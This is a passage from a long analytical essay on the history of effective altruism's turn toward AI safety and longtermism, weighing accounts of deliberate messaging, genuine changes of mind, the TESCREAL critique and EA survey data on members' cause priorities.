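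Beckstead (2013) made the philosophical case the same year in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, arguing that what matters most, from a global perspective, is the path our descendants will follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. Preventing extinction is one way to affect that path, but small changes of direction may matter too. Beckstead also discussed the problem that Karnofsky had called Pascal's mugging. Several principles about tiny chances of enormous gains seem obvious but contradict one another. Beckstead had no solution, and proposed that we keep using the inconsistent principles "tastefully" until somebody finds a better set.

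In his doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead thanked Ord for comments and Shulman for extensive written feedback. He also thanked Lee and Campbell, with whom he had started the poverty group at Rutgers. According to the EA Forum, the thesis interested many effective altruists in longtermism, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the next year, interested many in AI safety. Because they learned about the two ideas from different works, people could come to one without the other.

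In their November 2013 essay *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, Beckstead and Shulman held that doing the most good largely comes down to doing what is best for humanity over the very long run. The five causes they wanted to investigate first were immigration reform, better forecasting, "philanthropic infrastructure", catastrophic risks and the integrity of research. AI could fall under catastrophic risks, but they did not list it separately, even though Shulman had called it the dominant existential risk six years earlier. The essay is the clearest sign from these years that committed longtermists saw their view as a general approach to philanthropy.

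### Bostrom addresses the effective altruists

Bostrom brought the two ideas together for Good Done Right, a conference at All Souls College, Oxford, in July 2014. Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead and Parfit also spoke there. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) discussed arguments that could completely overturn a plan, as when a hiker who has been carefully adjusting their route discovers that the compass magnet has come loose. He thought utilitarians were especially likely to encounter such arguments, because most of what they care about lies in a distant future that nobody has experienced.

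His remedy was a set of signposts, simple goals that usually point in the right direction. A chess player who can't calculate to the end of the game counts pieces and checks the safety of the king. A utilitarian, Bostrom suggested, could try to minimise the total existential risk that humanity will face, and then ask whether more or less of various things would help:

| | Bostrom's tentative view in 2014 |
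|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Slower progress |
| Artificial intelligence | Somewhat slower than it would otherwise be |
| Ways to control AI | Faster progress |
| The leading AI project's advantage over its rivals | Large, ideally many years |
| The effective altruism movement | Faster and better growth |
| International peace and cooperation | More |
| Economic growth | Very hard to tell |

He wanted slower hardware because powerful computers might let people build AI sooner and with less understanding of what they were doing. He gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The mailing list might make the world worse, because its main effect could be to bring AI closer.

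In the talk, he presented AI safety and effective altruism, whose growth he called "robustly good", as ways to protect the long-term future. He hardly mentioned reasons that concern only people alive today. But his concern for the long-term future also gave him a reason to want superintelligence. He thought it should come before advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines from single atoms, because a superintelligence could protect us from dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not protect us from a dangerous superintelligence. He also thought that any future that made full use of our potential would include superintelligence.

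Bostrom described the signposts as tentative even in his own view. He recommended that people who are unsure about ethics imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and act on the compromises the delegates reach. The talk therefore shows what leading effective altruists were discussing among themselves, with MIRI staff in the room, rather than the movement's programme.

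### What the public read in 2015

MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, published the following year, gives a different impression of effective altruism. It explains how to compare charities, careers and purchases, and most of its examples concern the health and income of poor people. It briefly covers global catastrophic risks near the end, in a comparison of possible causes, and barely mentions AI safety. Gleiberman quotes MacAskill later describing the book as all about improving the lives of the extreme poor. MacAskill also wrote at least eleven pieces for the news site Quartz between 2013 and 2015, on subjects from carbon offsets to the ice bucket challenge, and none of the headlines mentions AI or human extinction.

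MacAskill had been discussing the subject on forums since at least 2012, so he left it out by choice. Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, also from 2015, does cover it. The last chapter explains Bostrom's argument about existential risk and MIRI's case for friendly AI in some detail. Singer presented these as the outer reaches of a philosophical conversation and told readers they could ignore them: "If these discussions lead in strange directions, never mind."

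That summer, Dylan Matthews of Vox criticised effective altruists for relying on Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of human life, and Scott Alexander replied to the reasoning on his blog, Slate Star Codex. This public argument about whether concern for the far future was taking over effective altruism began two years before anyone used the word "longtermism".

Both ideas were present before the movement had a name, so any history in which effective altruists discovered AI or the far future after 2015 is wrong. It is harder to establish whether the same people held both. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) names 16 people, including Anthis, who used Felicifia and remained active in the movement after 2012. The list includes Ord, MacAskill and Shulman, but also people who came mainly for animals or utilitarian theory, and people could post on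 a forum where others discussed AI without sharing their conclusions. Ord, Beckstead, Matheny and Shulman are well documented as having held both ideas. Karnofsky shared the interest in catastrophes but not the confidence in MIRI, and hardly anything is known about what the first 64 members of Giving What We Can thought about extinction.

It is harder to show that the ideas were central. Gleiberman collected more than 4,800 texts but concentrated on those by leaders and committed members, so her examples can show that prominent people held a view, but not what share of the movement did. A better test is what the organisations asked people to do. Until late 2014 the pledge was about poverty, and GiveWell's top charities worked on health and poverty throughout the period. By that test, AI and the far future were central at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute from early on, and one option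 among several at 80,000 Hours. Most newcomers were first asked to sign the pledge and give to the recommended charities, and neither request involved AI or the far future.

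## How researchers and participants explain the turn to AI

Effective altruists' priorities changed visibly around 2016. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority that year, and 80,000 Hours began to put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. Ord, Shulman and others had worried about extinction for a decade or so by then. Perhaps leaders began to say in public what they had long believed, or perhaps members changed their minds as AI improved. A few well-placed people who happened to know one another may also have influenced everyone else. The explanation affects how closely we should link AI safety to longtermism, because someone who turned to AI safety after watching AI improve may have needed no new belief about the far future.

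### One message for newcomers and another for insiders

Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at Antwerp, argues that AI and existential risk were on the movement's agenda from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight". In her view, the movement talked to newspaper readers and new recruits about ending poverty, while committed members discussed AI and extinction on their own forums.

To reach this conclusion, she followed the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part, opening forum accounts or entering private channels. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. Others came from the websites of about 90 people and from more than 233 organisations, and ranged from tax returns to recordings of meetings. She also recovered deleted web pages from archives and traced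 grants between organisations.

She did not interview anyone, because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on how to talk to journalists and researchers, and she expected people to write more frankly on the forums. Her few direct enquiries did not go well. When she asked the centre to confirm that it had bought a manor house near Oxford, it asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, so she got the deeds from the public land registry.

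Much of her argument concerns words that both audiences used but understood differently:

| Phrase | What newcomers took it to mean | What committed members meant |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter wherever they are born | People matter whenever they are born |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Estimates of expected value, often from subjective probabilities |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, disease and factory farming | Unsafe AI and biotechnology, or technological stagnation |
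| Openness to unusual ideas | Deworming may help schools more than books do | AI safety may do more good than GiveWell's charities |

Gleiberman calls this shared vocabulary a "credibility bridge" because recruits who have accepted each phrase in its familiar sense find it easier to accept the stranger one. But the vocabulary would be the same if effective altruists had followed a principle further than they expected. If a child's distance from us in space doesn't reduce our duty to help her, it is natural to ask whether distance in time does. The double meanings therefore show how someone could move from funding bednets to working on AI, but not whether anyone planned that shift.

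The centre did plan how people would become more involved. In 2018 it described a "funnel" with six levels: audience, followers, participants, contributors, core and leadership. It called the loss of people who lost interest along the way "leakage". In earlier years the movement had concentrated on reaching a wide audience through popular books, talks and newspaper columns. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the centre, warned that mass media were reducing the movement's ideas to slogans about earning money and giving it to GiveWell's charities. The centre then put more effort into long conversations with fewer people, and by 2018 it was mainly helping contributors join the core.

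The centre defined the funnel's levels by understanding and commitment, so a person could in principle reach the core by working on malaria. Gleiberman matches the levels to causes, with poverty at the top and AI at the bottom. The organisers of the movement's 2017 survey lend her some support, as they used the funnel in the same way, saying that poverty was easiest for newcomers to relate to and that AI became more appealing with time.

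### How far the texts show a plan

The best evidence of a deliberate strategy is a 2011 exchange on the forum Felicifia. A high-school student had noticed that High Impact Careers, soon to become 80,000 Hours, always talked about saving lives. A user called utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly right, and that the organisation should talk publicly about saving lives and let its most committed members hear about existential risk. It could then direct resources to reducing that risk if an excellent opportunity came along, utilitymonster said. Gleiberman does not reveal who utilitymonster was, but Ord and MacAskill used the same forum under their own names and never disputed the claim to be a leader.

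In the same exchange, utilitymonster estimated that 10–15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members, who had promised to fight poverty, were heavily interested in existential risk. This is one person's guess, but utilitymonster approved of the two-level approach and had no obvious reason to understate the figure.

Similar remarks followed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the parts of effective altruism unrelated to existential risk mattered only because they might eventually get more people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander, who supported AI charities, thought people like himself should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his organisation, Raising for Effective Giving, prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

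Other members disliked this. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions to effective altruism full of examples about poverty, and urged everyone to name the cause they thought best. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the focus on the far future but was uneasy that outsiders heard about malaria nets and only people who got more involved heard about the far future. He compared the structure, with some exaggeration, to "a conspiracy or a church".

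These quotations show that several influential people wanted to lead with poverty because it was easier to sell, but not that the founders took up poverty for that reason. Yudkowsky ran neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can, and Ord had explained his reasons for starting Giving What We Can in 2007 by talking about famine and blindness. Gleiberman concludes that the founders and core leaders regarded work on poverty as "merely a first step" in converting recruits, which goes further than her evidence. She also accepts that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. Someone could sincerely think that bednets save lives and are the better subject for a newspaper column, while also thinking that AI safety would save more lives.

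Her focus on leaders and committed members makes it hard to judge how common any of this was. She gave priority to their writings and to posts about how to present effective altruism to outsiders, so her collection was bound to include a lot of discussion of messaging. She also separates "grassroots" effective altruists, who came for the public message, from "EAs", for whom the movement is a central part of their lives. She holds that the movement is essentially what its founders and leaders say it is. Under that definition, the priorities of thousands of donors to poverty charities hardly count as evidence about what effective altruism was.

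A text may not reveal its author's intention either. MacAskill, for example, left AI almost entirely out of *Doing Good Better*. He may have wanted to draw readers in with an easier subject, or thought in 2015 that the case for AI work was too uncertain for a popular book. Reading more forum posts won't establish his reason, and an interview might not have done so.

### When discretion becomes deception

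Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on animal ethics and is sympathetic to effective altruism, asks in *Esoteric Altruism* (2023) whether the movement might need to keep some of its aims private. He starts from an old problem for utilitarians. If people who try to do the most good usually make things worse, utilitarianism would require its followers to stop promoting it. A theory might still be correct in that case, but a practical project has little point if nobody should take it up.

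Sebo describes three ways in which effective altruism could go wrong. Its ultimate aim might have almost nothing to do with its daily work, as if people who looked at planets through telescopes called themselves a string theory club. Its members might have to deceive outsiders systematically, or to deceive themselves. He suspects that effective altruism has each of these features to a moderate and mostly harmless degree, but leaves open whether it does.

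His reasons for discretion differ from those of the forum writers, and they would not justify leaving AI out of a leaflet for fear of putting readers off. He thinks researchers should conceal details about AI or biology that could help someone cause a disaster. He would also be careful with longtermism itself, because people could use it to excuse definite harm to people alive now for the sake of a possible benefit to far more people later. He would therefore present it together with respect for rights and warnings against naive calculation.

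Sebo's distinctions help in judging whether poverty was a cover for AI, a question he does not discuss. He argues that systematic deception is bad for a group because someone may leak the secret and because secrecy limits the group's growth. Effective altruists were trying to grow, and argued about their public image on forums that anyone could read. Selective emphasis describes their conduct better than secrecy does. Even so, someone who joined to fight malaria and found that the most active members worked on something else could reasonably feel misled, just as a new member of the string theory club might. Sam Hilton, who organised groups for the movement, reported hearing this complaint from members. Later guides for organisers included instructions to mention AI early, to avoid the appearance of a "bait and switch".

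### Members who changed their minds

Many participants say, more simply, that people joined for one cause, heard arguments for another, and found them convincing. Several quotations in Gleiberman's study support this account. One member wrote in 2013 that discussions in the movement had shifted their focus from global poverty to animals and existential risk. Another came for GiveWell's top charities and took several years to accept the case for the long term, but "never felt duped". This member saw being willing to switch causes as a large part of what effective altruism meant.

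Some of these people did not need to change their values. In an online discussion of the movement's origins, one participant thought many members had always agreed that future people matter, but had not seen how to help them. Later they saw some ways, and the stakes seemed large enough to try. In this account, members changed their minds about an empirical premise, that work done now can help. The participant dated the stages of their own change to 2011, 2018 and 2022, and wondered whether they were projecting their experience onto everyone else.

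Someone who worked on existential risk from AI gave a similar explanation in a discussion of the longtermist turn. This person said effective altruists had come to think that human-level AI might plausibly arrive within a couple of decades, and that hardly anyone had checked how hard it would be to make it safe. The same person reported that Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, says he is not a longtermist, and that Karnofsky isn't "much of a longtermist" either. If so, two of the people with the most influence over money for AI safety did not come to it mainly out of concern for the far future. This evidence is second-hand, and the source admitted to paying more attention to AI than to other changes in the movement.

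Karnofsky is the best-documented example. He rejected the Singularity Institute in 2012, and in 2016 he published his reasons for changing his mind about AI risk. His detailed earlier criticism of the idea is hard to reconcile with the view that the leaders had all agreed from the start.

MacAskill's account is harder to match with the record. While promoting *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism, he recalled that the thought of helping unknown future people had at first "left me cold". He said he had spent his energy on more immediate problems, giving *Doing Good Better* as an example, but eventually came to accept the arguments. This suggests he changed his mind after that book came out in 2015, but Gleiberman found that as early as 2010 he was listing existential risk among the causes his organisations might support, and one participant in the discussion of origins remembers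 him as "definitely a longtermist in 2012". He may have been unmoved in 2009 and persuaded by 2012. In that case his memory is accurate, but his telling makes the change seem later than it was.

Accounts like these come mostly from people who stayed. Those who disliked the new priorities had less reason to be on the EA Forum years later, so the movement's change of mind may look more unanimous than it was. People also tend to remember being persuaded by arguments even when other influences contributed. One member admitted in 2020 to feeling "a vague obligation to join in", partly because nearly all the intelligent effective altruists they trusted seemed to have become longtermists.

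### Leaders, neighbours and luck

The person who started the discussion of the longtermist turn had taken the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014, drifted away, and returned in 2017 to a movement two or three times larger, in which existential risk was far more prominent. They wanted to know whether this change was itself a reason to believe in longtermism. The change would be evidence for longtermism if careful people had compared many ideas and kept the best, but much weaker evidence if it depended on who worked in the same building, who had used the Felicifia forum, or which cause a large donor happened to like.

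The author proposed a hypothetical experiment in which MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom were sent to different countries in 2008, to see what kind of movement would develop. They suggested that Peter Singer might be the nearest real case, since he was based in Australia and never made the same turn. Gleiberman reports that Singer apparently took the younger leaders' interest in AI for a thought experiment, and has expressed growing alarm about longtermism since 2019. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Singer also taught at Princeton for many years. By 2008 he had been writing about poverty and animals for more than three decades, so distance isn't the only possible explanation for why he kept his views.

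Shulman and Matheny had also reached similar conclusions without sharing an office with Bostrom, though they read him online. Participants in the discussion of origins found an example of independent discovery too. In 2008 a Felicifia user, Edward Miller, proposed judging causes by their "utility, attainability and obscurity". Four years later Karnofsky described a very similar test, which effective altruists now know as importance, tractability and neglectedness. One participant thought it 90% likely that neither Karnofsky nor Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed another version, had seen the Felicifia discussion. If people can arrive at the same three criteria separately, an early text that resembles a later belief may not be its source.

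A participant who had watched from abroad remembered the movement's leaders driving the turn to AI. In this account, a minority from LessWrong had always thought AI supremely important, and their view was unusually common among staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Around 2014, people on Facebook were already saying that some staff saw work on poverty as a way to funnel people towards AI. From about 2015, the people worried about AI won over the main leaders one by one, though the participant said they were no longer following the movement closely by then. Another participant had once had the impression that 80,000 Hours measured its success by how many people it moved into AI work, but could no longer justify it and suspected it was unfair.

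Some people in the discussion of origins denied that there had been a pivot, since the long-term future was one of the four main subjects at the 2013 summit. Others replied that nobody disputed its presence, but they worried that it had gone from one cause among several to dominating the movement's introductory material and funding.

### A single family of ideologies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, trace the connection to shared intellectual roots. They group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Extropians hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, and singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence. Cosmists want minds to spread through the universe, and the rationalists here are the people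 around LessWrong. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* traces the acronym to a series on eugenics that Torres edited for the site.

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities, come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve populations by influencing who had children. They say that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain common among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They recommend building systems for well-defined tasks instead, because developers can work out safety procedures for those.

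Effective altruism has personal connections to transhumanism. Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and Bostrom published his paper on existential risk in a transhumanist journal. Gleiberman also points to Pablo Stafforini, who founded the Argentine branch of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003 and later helped MacAskill research *Doing Good Better*, the movement's best-known book about helping the poor.

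However, groups with shared origins don't necessarily share beliefs. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, not everyone linked to these ideologies accepts all the views in question, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist institute, objected that the label combines philosophies that contradict one another. Brennan, who had earlier criticised effective altruists for hiding their interest in AI, made a similar objection in a magazine with ties to the movement. All three had some sympathy with the groups under attack, but examples support their objection. A GiveWell donor who wants fewer children to die of malaria need not hope for superintelligence, and MIRI wants companies to stop trying to build it.

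Supporters of the thesis account for MIRI by arguing that hope of a technological paradise and fear of extinction belong together, since a technology powerful enough to bring the first could also bring the second. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) restates this argument, which fits Bostrom well. But if both building AGI and campaigning against it count as signs of the same ideology, the theory can't predict which of the two a believer will do, even though a government dealing with believers would most want to know that.

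Silva also reports that a language model classified 2,182 of the 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 as mainly about safety. Only eight of these mentioned race in their abstracts, and none made it central. The method produced part of this gap, because each paper could belong to only one category and the definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. The result shows more clearly that researchers treat the two subjects separately than why they do.

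One argument that Silva quotes does not depend on longtermism. When asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that extinction "is not something in the very distant future" and that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was dead. Critics may reasonably find this dismissive, but the argument is about the danger to people now alive and would be just as strong if no future generations were expected.

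The thesis also addresses a somewhat different question from Gleiberman's. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the technology industry. The paper could be right about that and still explain little about why a student who joined effective altruism to donate bednets moved to AI safety in 2016.

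### How a community keeps its beliefs going

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the people around AI safety recruit members and produce knowledge. The paper appeared in the same journal issue as the TESCREAL paper. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue started from the view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. The paper's account is therefore likely to be critical, just as accounts on the EA Forum are likely to be friendly.

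The study is an ethnography, a description of a group through its everyday practices. It examines web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research papers and cash-prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk and AGI have merged into one "epistemic community" that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. They describe ideas from effective altruism and longtermism as foundational to the new field.

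They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a university group to discuss the ethics of technology, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. These discussions lead to a job building language models at a technology company. The student keeps reading safety papers posted on the forums, and eventually notices that the same community is influencing companies, journalists and governments. The process doesn't require anyone to hide anything, because the student gains friends, reading and a better job along the way, and each step makes the next easier.

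This helps to explain how beliefs about AI spread and last once a community exists. It is less useful for explaining why the community formed or judging whether its beliefs are true, since universities and churches also sustain their ideas through recruitment and shared reading. Effective altruists were especially active in the forums, career advice and prizes studied, so a study of these will find effective altruism near the centre. Such a study could easily miss a researcher who came to AI safety from computer security or aircraft engineering and never read the forums. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities concerned with AI's harms in any depth, so it is unclear how distinctive their findings are.

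One could test whether the community checks its own claims less than other scientists do. Navaie (2026) took a first step in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* by examining ten papers on making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. Navaie also describes independent checking as limited in mainstream AI research, so the result may reflect a weakness of computer science in general.

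Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and find a different similarity. They argue that in all three areas, effective altruists rely on claims to scientific and technical expertise to justify where money should go, and that their ambitions are varied and contested. If that is right, a person could move from deworming to AI and keep the same idea of a good charitable project, one based on calculation and technical expertise. This would help to explain why the change came easily to people who had never been transhumanists.

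### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Giving What We Can tied its members' donations to poverty for about five years. This counts against the idea that poverty was a cover for AI from the start, because founders with that plan would likely have kept the pledge vague enough to redirect the money later. The idea partly fits 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found as he had Giving What We Can. It had no such restriction, and utilitymonster hoped to use it to direct resources to existential risk when a good opportunity came.

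If the open-inquiry account is right, people should have changed their minds after AI improved. Karnofsky's change fits this, since it came after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, and a program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. But Shulman was already calling AI the greatest existential risk in 2007, when AI systems could do little that was alarming. The earliest believers relied on abstract arguments, and later ones had more evidence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also come out by then, though, and more money was available, so we can't tell from timing alone how much of the later change was due to progress in AI.

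Inquiry should also lead some people from AI back to poverty. Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, thought in 2016 that more people moved from poverty to the far future than the reverse, and suggested that those who chose the far future tended to be cleverer and better informed. A recruitment funnel would produce the same imbalance. So would departures, because a group's average opinion changes when dissenters leave, even if nobody is persuaded. Gleiberman notes that many who resisted the new emphasis seem to have drifted away since 2018. Separating these causes would require following the same members over several years, including those who left.

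If leaders drove the change, the organisations should have changed their priorities before ordinary members did. There is some evidence that they did, since members complained in 2018 that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were setting priorities that the wider community did not share. The person who started the discussion of the longtermist turn suggested a better test, which was to check whether opinion on the EA Forum changed before or after the large organisations' messages did. The posts are dated, so anyone could do this, but nobody in the discussion did. Even a clear result would not explain why the leaders themselves had changed, and Karnofsky's reasons may have been good ones.

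If longtermism was what moved people to AI, those who didn't believe in it should mostly have stayed with poverty and animals. Moskovitz is a counterexample, if the report of his views is accurate. Gleiberman thinks such distinctions hardly matter, because arguments from existential risk and from longtermism promote "the same exact activities" and leaders choose between them according to the audience. She cites a comment in which MacAskill recommends a "toolkit of memes" for different people, though he limited it to ideas that its users actually believe. Both arguments support the same grant for technical safety research, but they can lead to very different answers about how long to delay superintelligence, so a person's reason for joining may matter more as that decision gets closer.

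## Who works on AI safety and what reasons they give

People who work on AI safety may be motivated by concern for people alive now, for the distant future, or for both. Researchers have surveyed effective altruists regularly since the mid-2010s, and people who work on AI safety occasionally. But no published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether they would do the same work if future generations didn't count. We have to rely on answers to related questions, which depend a great deal on who received the survey.

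### How effective altruists' priorities changed

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, runs the EA Survey, in which respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale from "no resources" to "top priority". Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, but support for work on AI has grown steadily. Pedersen and Moss (2025) report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that the two had drawn level by the latest wave. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022, and about 1,850 in 2024.

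| Cause (2024) | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Respondents could rate several causes highly, so one cause's rating could rise without another's falling. Ratings of most causes rose between 2015 and 2020. They have diverged since then, and only the ratings of AI and animal welfare rose between 2022 and 2024.

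Some of the change came from people who switched causes. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, or nearly a quarter of all respondents in each case. This fits the recollections of members who joined because of global poverty and were later persuaded to work on something else. But the survey put the long-term future and catastrophic risks in a single category, so we can't tell which of the two attracted the people who moved towards it.

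The respondents also chose to take part, and someone who gives to GiveWell's charities every month but never reads the movement's forums is unlikely to have heard of the survey. The most involved members favour AI more, so if the survey reaches too many of them, it exaggerates the movement's support for AI work. When Pedersen and Moss asked people to divide the movement's resources, self-described highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term ones. Fewer people responded in 2024, so some of the apparent change in opinion may have come from people dropping out.

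### Whether supporters of AI work are longtermists

Since 2022 the survey has also asked whether the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, a claim close to strong longtermism. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. Average agreement was very slightly lower in 2024, and the answers still formed two clusters, one agreeing and one disagreeing.

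These figures limit how far longtermism can explain support for AI safety. If about 70% of respondents call AI a top or near-top priority and only 46% accept the longtermist statement, then at least 24% give AI a high rating without accepting the statement. That is about a third of the people who rate AI highly. The two percentages come from different waves of the survey, but agreement with the statement fell slightly between them, which would, if anything, make this group larger. Some people in the group may hold the weaker form of longtermism, which the survey didn't ask about.

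Longtermists are still more likely than others to favour AI work. Pedersen and Moss found a moderate association between accepting the longtermist statement and rating AI highly, but none for biosecurity or nuclear security. This is surprising if effective altruists see engineered pandemics and AI mainly as threats to the long-term future. People who rated AI highly were also more comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a large effect, and more willing to risk having no impact. They may therefore differ from other members partly in how they treat low probabilities of success, and not only in whose lives they count.

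A reader asked the survey team why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause when so many effective altruists expect it to become dangerous within ten years. A team member replied that the 2024 report had not classified it, but that people who rated AI highly gave nearly twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes, and less to near-term ones. However, that option was worded "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone afraid of dying from AI in 2032 would have had good reason to choose it even if they cared nothing about the distant future. The association with the statement about the long-term future is therefore better evidence than the division of resources.

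The movement's leaders also see a difference between AI safety and effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reports the views of 25 people who attended a meeting of organisations that support the movement. Of several statements about AI, they agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism. They also tended to think that most outreach about AI should leave out the movement's ideas, and that top universities should have separate student groups for the two. On average they would have given 27% of the movement's resources to AI. The organisers chose attendees partly for their knowledge of branding and funding, so these answers may reflect concern about the movement's reputation as well as their views on what AI safety needs.

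### What surveys have asked alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 for each eligible response. The alignment researchers worked at more than 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they helped to lead an alignment organisation.

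The published results on longtermism cover only the effective altruists. About a quarter of them agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about a quarter approved of its shift in that direction. These respondents had expected more than 40% of the community to agree with each statement. They also considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. But AE Studio had excluded people who did technical alignment work from this group, and those people are probably among the effective altruists most favourable to AI safety.

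David Moss, one of the researchers behind the EA Survey, disputed the conclusion that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism. His own data included more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations, and they ranked AI and biosecurity above the other causes. He added that people may call a cause "promising" because it is young and undeveloped, without wanting to give it the most money. AE Studio replied that its respondents were all active members and that the two surveys had asked different questions. Both points are fair, and the disagreement shows that a change of wording can easily reverse the order of the causes.

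AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers provides less information about their reasons. On a questionnaire about moral values, they put less weight on compassion than the effective altruists did, and more on liberty. In written comments, some said that the typical alignment researcher, unlike the typical effective altruist, has a technical background and does practical work on AI. More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but a person might want that for the sake of either people alive today or future generations.

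More than 70% of the two groups together showed very little preference for money now over money later, which AE Studio thought made sense for longtermists. On the questionnaire, people chose between a smaller sum today and a larger one within about six months. Patience over that period is very weak evidence of what someone thinks we owe to people born in ten thousand years.

Other surveys leave the same gap. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved in longtermist work or interested in it. The survey was by invitation only, so it can't show how common longtermism is among people who work on AI. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts what the field was trying to achieve, but avoided philosophical arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 safety researchers, academics and people in industry,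 more than three-quarters of whom thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. It explored why experts disagree about the danger, rather than why those who fear it consider it so important.

The most recent polls, from 2026, ask about a related subject. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers and then a larger number of people online. Its *What is the alignment community thinking* includes the statement that reducing the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is now more important than reducing existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the researchers averaged +1.2 and the online respondents −1.2. The researchers were not typical of the alignment field, since by one reader's count about half of them worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.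 The statement also compares two kinds of disaster that could both matter to someone who counts future lives.

A more useful survey would ask alignment researchers whether they would choose the same work if they counted only people alive today. It could also ask how many years they would delay superintelligence to make extinction less likely. Until someone asks such questions, we can't say what share of the field is longtermist, or how many researchers would leave if they stopped believing in longtermism.

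### Scientists who give other reasons

Several of the best-known advocates of AI safety came to it from computer science. Stuart Russell, for example, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he worries, like Shulman and Thornley, about capable machines that pursue badly specified objectives. He compares their makers to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat. Russell would prefer machines that remain uncertain about what people want, because such machines would have a reason to ask us and to let us switch them off.

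This argument doesn't need a premise about future generations, because a powerful machine with the wrong objective would endanger whoever was alive at the time. Russell expected that to include many people living today. In 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, compared the prospect of advanced AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They doubted that we would wait until the aliens arrived to prepare.

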